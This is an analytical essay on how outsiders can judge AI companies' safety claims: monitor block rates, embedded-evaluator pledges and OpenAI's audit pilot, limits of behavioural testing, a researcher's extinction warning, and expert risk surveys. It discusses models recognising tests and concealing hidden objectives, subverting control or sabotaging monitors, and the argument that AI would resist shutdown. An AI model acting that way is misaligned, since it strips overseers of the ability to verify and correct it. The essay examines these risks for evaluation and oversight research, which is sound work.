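Outsiders would learn more from how long similar projects took before and after, or from a direct measure of results. In November, OpenAI published one such measure, a history of its models' perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, which relayed TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the scores with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Even accurate scores would show only how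 much the models had improved, not how much of the improvement was due to AI.

Anthropic's figures on supervising its own AI agents have a similar limitation. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 that month. The low rate could mean that the agents seldom tried anything harmful or that the monitor seldom noticed when they did. To find out which, someone would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor blocked.

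### What a proper audit would require

Outside auditors could do such tests if companies let them in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants examine a company's books. Miles Brundage, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and his colleagues argued that companies cannot earn justified trust just by publishing more, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them.

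Brundage and his co-authors defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more internal information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. The researchers recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet, so on their account even a very good audit in 2026 would leave some possibility of deception.

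They also wanted each finding to expire when the facts it depends on change, which can happen within days for an AI system. They proposed a body to supervise the auditors, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The co-authors included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI systems. These organisations could gain from more auditing, though the admission that the best audits are not yet possible does little to promote their services.

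In September 2026 the leading companies promised something closer to this. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a developer's internal systems, records or staff, and promised them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

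- Evaluators are independent. No AI company owns them or does significant other business with them, their pay does not depend on their findings, and they keep full editorial control.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
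- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which it published, explains why access matters. Outside testers have usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and the model may have learned to recognise tests. Apollo argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess whole training runs, including the intermediate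 versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs.

### Testing a safety case claim by claim

"The model is safe" is too vague for an assessor to confirm. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation instead proposed to examine four narrower questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. OpenAI's version turns them into claims that could each prove false:

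1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The value of evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has attempted subversion, then learns that the company's monitors found no attempt. If the monitors would have caught an attempt 90 per cent of the time, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If they would have caught it only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. An assessor who had examined the logs but not the monitors could not say which detection rate to use.

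Separate claims also make partial results useful. If Apollo found good evidence for the second claim but none for the third, readers would know which part of OpenAI's case remained unsupported.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised "deep access" and linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Transluce had set out its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

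| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
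| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools |

OpenAI also expects METR to carry out a second assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitors. None of the four agreements covers the share of OpenAI's research that AI does, so none would provide the kind of check needed for Anthropic's 26 per cent figure.

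OpenAI meets some of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. It has admitted several organisations, and they have been able to describe their terms publicly. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can also take complaints to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted report.

The access is much narrower than the Forum asked for. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.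 The assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays criticism of the programme. They must also involve OpenAI's management before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved.

The assessors write their own conclusions, but OpenAI has considerable control over the evidence they can publish. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader category than the Forum's. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because most of the agents in July's attack ran on an unreleased model.

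Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo could therefore use an employee's tip to decide where to look, but could not cite the tip by itself as evidence in its report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Unlike the others' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work. He also mentioned a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which, if true, suggests Goodfire values its independence.

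### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of July's attack, went further, writing that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected most to the limits on conversations, because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Assessors who must choose which records to request may never learn that an important one exists.

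OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no industry standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Raila's reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. A company takes a real security risk if it lets outsiders read everything on their first day, and no law required OpenAI to admit anyone. But the reply does not answer the complaint about the pledge. Altman himself promised to match Anthropic's employee-like access, and by Transluce's own account OpenAI has not provided that.

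In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of Apollo's work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted that scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. An employee replied that the part was the whole training run of a frontier model (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026, in Arabic). Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

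Outsiders cannot tell who is right without reading the contract, which limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage in its announcement, and the plural gives Meinke's complaint some support. One training run, however complete, could not establish Apollo's third claim, because that claim is about what models do when OpenAI's staff use them.

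The dispute also shows the value of Apollo's insistence on the right to explain the limits of its work in public. Without that right, readers might have read a favourable report in the spring and assumed that Apollo had seen everything it asked for.

### Anthropic's own pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote at the end of November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he called for a law requiring them. Starting this work does not show that Anthropic has kept its promise to give evaluators employee-like access. To judge that, outsiders should ask Anthropic the same questions they would ask OpenAI, including which staff and messages the evaluators can reach and who decides what the evaluators publish.

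Anthropic announced at the same time that it had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, asked how anyone outside the company could know this, since nobody else had seen the original date. The post was scathing about the announcement but still accepted that Anthropic had moved something. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a public share sale, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

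A good way to judge a claim without seeing the records is to check whether the company could be penalised for making it falsely, because that threat makes a false statement less likely. The filing is stronger evidence of the delay than of Anthropic's explanation for it. An embedded evaluator could go further and compare the dates with the company's internal plans.

### Claims that no test of behaviour can verify

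Even with full access to a company's tests, outside assessors could not verify some claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that observing what a model does cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that never had one. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's credence that the model is concealing an objective in this way.

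They accept that tests of behaviour can support other claims. A model that breaks into a simulated network plainly can do so. Such tests can also put useful bounds on a model's bias or on well-defined abilities. The difficulty is with claims that something hidden is absent.

Testing can catch a model that hides its deception imperfectly. A model that revealed its deception in 1 per cent of tests would get through 300 of them undetected only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean record from 300 tests would be good evidence against that sort of model. But this calculation assumes that the model might reveal itself in any test. A model that recognises tests, and misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, could pass 3,000 as easily as 300. This is a realistic possibility, because research by Apollo and OpenAI has found that models may behave differently when they know that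 someone is testing them.

Seth and Sankarapu recommend adding evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If deceptive responses were very rare, most of the probes' alarms would still be false, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. The researchers who built the probes also knew which responses were deceptive, whereas an assessor looking for an unknown objective has no such examples to start from.

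Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods cannot yet verify on their own that a model has no hidden objectives. Independent assessors also rarely get the access they need to a model's internals. Goodfire is due to have such access at OpenAI, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### What a favourable report would be worth

The first reports from these assessments may well be favourable. How much they should reassure anyone depends on how likely the assessors were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an assessor notices nine in ten of the serious problems that appear in the records examined, and never raises a false alarm. The table starts from a 50 per cent probability that there is no problem.

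| Share of relevant records examined | Chance of missing a real problem | Credence that there is none after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 58% |
| 60% | 46% | 68% |
| 95% | 15% | 87% |

The investigators of July's attack moved from roughly the first row to the last when OpenAI supplied the transcripts they had found missing. The figures also hold only if the missing records are a random selection. If a company steered assessors away from the records it was worried about, even 95 per cent coverage would provide little assurance.

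Limited access weakens an unfavourable finding much less than a favourable one. If METR finds that a model sabotaged its own monitoring in one training run, the sabotage happened regardless of what OpenAI withheld. An assessor who sees only part of the evidence might misunderstand an innocent event, but OpenAI would have a strong incentive to supply the missing context.

A favourable report also covers only what the assessor examined. If Apollo found no encouragement of subversion in one model's training, that would be evidence about that training run and weaker evidence about the next model, which OpenAI might train differently. It would not support a headline that independent experts had found OpenAI's models safe. Readers can begin with the limitations, and Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

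## A former Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction

Employees of AI companies can see much of what outside assessors must request, so an employee's warning may contain information that no company has published. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views.

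### What Coxon claimed

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon's resignation thread at length. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded calm in the press had admitted their fear in private. He expected "superhuman systems" that could soon hack anything and acquire real power. He called both OpenAI and Anthropic irresponsible, for different reasons. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

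In interviews he made narrower claims. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. He feared a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He was therefore calling it irresponsible to join the race, and readers who thought he was reporting broken safety rules misunderstood him.

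Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves.

### What an insider's word adds

Most of his grounds were already open to outsiders in some form:

| Claim | Coxon's grounds | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues fear extinction | Private conversations | What colleagues say publicly |
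| Anthropic staff speak of "crunch time" and "endgame" | He heard them | Nothing, unless other staff confirm it |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Daily work | Published research |
| OpenAI's agents attacked another company | Public reports | The same reports |
| Training is becoming more efficient, at a rising rate | Internal figures | A chart without numbers |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Reasoning from the rest | Nothing yet |

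Coxon heard firsthand what his colleagues told him, so his account of it deserves considerable weight. His job also taught him how quickly models were improving. But his forecast depends on other things too, such as whether a far more capable system would turn against people and what governments would do before then. Anyone who has read the public research can estimate those about as well as he can.

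Coxon's report of his colleagues' fear is weak evidence for the forecast. Suppose a reader gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, and thinks AI staff would widely fear it with probability 0.9 if it were coming and 0.6 if it were not. The second figure is high because people who worry about AI often go to work on it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so learning for certain that staff fear extinction would raise the reader's estimate from 5 per cent to about 7. Coxon's report cannot raise it further, and it should move many readers less because they already knew about the fear. Gizmodo called his statement "not-at-all breaking news", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also noted that others had issued much the same warning before.

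### The chart without numbers

In November Coxon gave a reason that does rest on evidence the public lacks. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports him saying that a slide from Anthropic's investor presentation had been "a major factor" in his decision to leave. The slide shows how the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code changes from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing. Coxon left before the last month on the chart, so he presumably saw an earlier version or the figures behind it.

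He described the progress as "superexponential", meaning that the growth rate is itself rising. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line and a rising growth rate as a line that bends upwards. Readers could see such a bend without numbers on the axis, but they would need to trust the position of the points, and a footnote warns that these come from internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this left the chart with no content. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was routine legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously.

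Coxon says he would like to discuss the absolute figures but will not break his confidentiality agreement. That is a good reason for silence, but it means outsiders have only his word to go on. Anthropic has not commented on the slide. Its offer document mentions a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency", but that figure measures revenue per unit of computing, so it cannot confirm his reading of the slide. Coxon concedes that the chart does not strictly imply that software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

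### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* misreported his figure as under 10 per cent. It did mention his follow-up post, which pointed out that Anthropic had found little danger of this kind from present models in its own risk report.

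Hubinger knows best what he believes, and he was still working at Anthropic when he spoke. His statement that there is no plan deserves particular weight because finding one is his team's job and the admission embarrasses his employer. His 10 per cent figure is a personal estimate, and he did not show in his post how he arrived at it.

The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may worry more because they know more, but Anthropic may also promote people who share its founders' fears, and an outsider cannot separate the two explanations. Marks also cited a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Signing it does not require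 believing that AI will kill people.

### Former staff who laughed

Other insiders disagreed. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, says they thought such claims were too hypothetical and lacked concrete evidence.

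A laugh from an unnamed person is weaker testimony than Coxon's because it comes without a reason, and readers cannot tell whether the person holds shares in a company that regulation would hurt. It is almost worthless as evidence about extinction, but these sources are as much witnesses as Coxon is to what people in the industry believe. They show that "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them, though Hubinger, Marks and others show that it does include some people in important positions.

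A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there told the BBC that the fear seemed exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Coxon mentioned a scenario in which AI agents make and use biological weapons, but did not explain how they would do it. He could have outlined the main steps without giving a recipe. The missing detail is a good reason to withhold belief, but calling the fear exaggerated is a further claim. By Truzzi's rule, that claim needs evidence that the danger is smaller than Coxon thinks.

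Two of the BBC's sources were named and made claims that can be assessed. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, said that people joked partly because the idea was so old, so some of them may have been laughing at the sudden fuss. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, objected that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. This is an argument against certainty, but neither Coxon's warning nor Hubinger's estimate depends on inevitability. Coxon wrote "could", and Hubinger's estimate leaves room for an almost 90 per cent chance that it will not happen.

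Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. This is also an assertion, since Trump cannot know the future any better than Coxon can.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Many people called the warnings "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story the AI industry itself has imposed. Critics have used "fear marketing" to make at least three charges, and each leads to a different prediction.

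Coxon did not stand to gain if his warning raised the value of Anthropic's shares. He told Mills that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He did keep shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if fear makes all AI look powerful. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called that stake "blood money" in November, drew ridicule for keeping it, and then promised to give its whole value to AI safety organisations. Because he made the promise after being ridiculed, it is weak evidence of his motives two months earlier. Giving up the Anthropic shares is better evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that his warning was correct.

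If Anthropic were using fear to sell shares, its prospectus should have emphasised the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down "quite a lot". Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously, so he may want more frankness than most readers would, and prospectuses are cautious documents. But Anthropic did advertise its technology's power in its video for investors, where co-founder Tom Brown said that progress could accelerate as Claude discovered ways to make training more efficient. Anthropic presented this self-improvement as a reason to buy, although Coxon's public warning treated it as a reason to stop.

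Marketing should bring in customers and money, but these warnings brought political trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The newsletter Big Technology argued that hearings and pauses could damage the companies' share sales, so the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. This makes it less likely that the warnings were a clever marketing plan, though they could still have been a clumsy attempt at marketing.

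The share sale doesn't show whether fear helped or hurt Anthropic. Reports before the sale mentioned a $2 trillion valuation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range announced on 10 November. The Standard reported $1.5 trillion for the sale on 18 November and $1.3 trillion after the first day's trading. These figures may not all count shares in the same way, and anyone could pick two of them to support either conclusion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year, which would attract investors regardless of what its former staff said.

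The second charge is that Coxon took part in a plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. Safety organisations did amplify his posts, and he had asked people in that community for advice, though he says he had already decided to leave. The Daily Wire (2026) accurately described his television appearances as a pitch for regulation, which he openly wants. But in November he asked for a pause in developing the most advanced models so that competitors could catch up, which someone plotting on behalf of the leading companies would be unlikely to request.

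Personal ambition fits the facts better. Big Technology pointed out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, and Coxon now plans to work for a non-profit. But a sincere person who had just left the industry might well do the same, so his plans hardly help to distinguish ambition from sincerity.

### Motive and argument

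A motive to issue a warning makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, because it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when it is false, so a motive alone is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

An argument does not depend on the speaker's word in this way. Coxon told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Readers can test that claim against what they know of other industries, and it would be just as strong or weak coming from a paid lobbyist. But Coxon's motives matter where his argument relies on premises that readers can't check, such as confidential training figures. His motives also give readers a reason to look for facts he may have left out.

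The same standards apply to Coxon's opponents. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage, questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia profits when others build more AI, which is a reason to give Huang's word less weight but would not weaken any argument he gave. His charge of irresponsibility is an objection to making such predictions, and they could still be true.

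### Goldman's tests applied to Coxon

Evidence about Coxon's interests is the most useful of Goldman's five kinds for judging his account of what his colleagues believe. Coxon gave up shares, and he weakened his own case by volunteering that he had seen no safety compromise at Anthropic. Agreement from other staff is also useful, because each can speak for their own beliefs.

It helps much less with the forecast. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected similar warnings from nine experts, but people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to post that week than people who were unconcerned. Many of them have also shared workplaces and reading. Coxon came across the idea at school in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, long before he joined an AI company. If his colleagues got it from the same book, their agreement adds little to Bostrom's reasoning.

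His credentials are real but narrow. He won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and his pretraining experience qualifies him to judge how fast models improve. He did not work on safety, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". His public arguments are too brief for a novice to learn much by seeing how well they withstand criticism.

He has almost no public track record as a forecaster. He says he greatly underestimated how fast models would advance in mathematics. His main warning cannot give him a record either, because he said only that extinction "could" happen. Survival beyond 2030 would not prove him wrong, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Some of his other statements are easier to check. In November he accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. Mowshowitz says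 the prospectus makes this the core of the business plan, which already supports the claim about Anthropic's intentions, and embedded evaluators could report whether the company has begun.

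## Extinction estimates, and sceptics who have studied the arguments

Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone but gave no probability. People who want a number usually turn to surveys of AI researchers. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told the Washington state broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". He was citing a survey by the research group AI Impacts, so readers can check his summary against its questions and results.

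### What the 10 per cent measures

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all the questions stayed the same from round to round, so the results are comparable. Scher's figure comes from a question about how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

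The latest answers date from December 2024, though AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 per cent replied. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, up from 5 per cent and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

Scher gave the right median but described the question too narrowly. Researchers who expect AI to leave people alive but permanently powerless would have included that in their estimates, so the median for "kills us all" may well be lower. The question also doesn't include the condition "if we keep building it". Some researchers may have given a low figure because they expect governments to step in, and might give a higher one if they assumed nobody would.

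The doubling of the median since 2023 exaggerates the change in opinion. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions, and across all of them 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If about 15 of those people had answered below 10 per cent, the combined median would have been below 10 per cent too. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when few people have changed their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

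Neither average shows how much the researchers disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that the lowest quarter of answers were at or below 1 per cent and the highest quarter at or above 25 per cent. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Goldman's novice, who hopes to rely on agreement among experts, would find very little here.

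The low response rate could also have distorted the result. Suppose 15 per cent of the researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more replied, but only 7.5 per cent of the rest did. Given the overall response rate of about 10 per cent, the more worried group would then be only about 34 per cent of the people invited, although they made up 51 per cent of those who answered. The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used.

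The wording of the question also affected the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its question. In that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked specifically about humans failing to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more probable than disaster from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, but the gap suggests that many gave a rough impression rather than a worked-out estimate.

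### Other figures of 10 per cent

Several unrelated estimates are also about 10 per cent, and readers can easily confuse them. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, which the Los Angeles Times used in the headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is one person's view. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes, but a catastrophe in that survey could be a financial loss.

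| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
| Hubinger | Death of all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | Death of all humans | Next decade | About 10% |
| 272 experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

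Other individuals give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no stated period, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI development. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving appeared in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its interviewees are not representative. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

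A reader who asks a chatbot to check the 10 per cent figure will probably get the same number back. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas nine in ten human answers in 2023 fell between 0 and 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys. If so, their answers are not independent evidence for the figure.

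A separate survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still favour such precautions.

### The argument in five steps

A survey reports conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning for the fear that AI will escape human control. In outline:

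1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a powerful system may pursue something they did not intend.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably also pursue certain subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.
3. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
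4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it will resist, because it could not achieve its goal if they succeeded.
5. A system with so great an advantage will be able to defeat their attempts, and people will not regain control.

King Midas illustrates the first step. He wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.

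Small differences in the probability given to each step produce large differences in the conclusion. Giving each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, yields about 33 per cent for all five, while giving each 50 per cent yields about 3 per cent. But multiplying in this way can understate the total risk, because disaster could come by another route. Swoboda and colleagues describe one that doesn't require a system with goals of its own, in which people use AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

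Someone who has never seen the five steps of the argument can reasonably say that a headline about a 10 per cent extinction estimate doesn't give them enough reason to believe it. But a sceptic who has studied the argument and rejects step 3 has to explain what is wrong with that step.

### Thorstad on growth and power

David Thorstad, the philosopher who asked effective altruists for "many excellent reasons", has given reasons for his own scepticism. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that long, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is unlikely. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress is also limited by the slowest part of the process, and faster hardware has often brought disappointingly small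 gains in what computers can do.

The dispute is about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of further progress, which would lead to an explosion in AI ability. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability doubles the rate at which it can do research, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9, the third less than 7, and the whole endless series fits into four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

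Thorstad's chip example is therefore less damaging to step 3 than it seems. The number of components doubled about every two years for some four decades, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means roughly 15 per cent more researchers for each doubling. A machine whose research output rose by more than 15 per cent with each doubling could keep up. Thorstad's good answer to this is that doubling the components does not make a machine twice as good at research. He points to chess, where computing power grew exponentially while programs' ratings rose only in a straight line.

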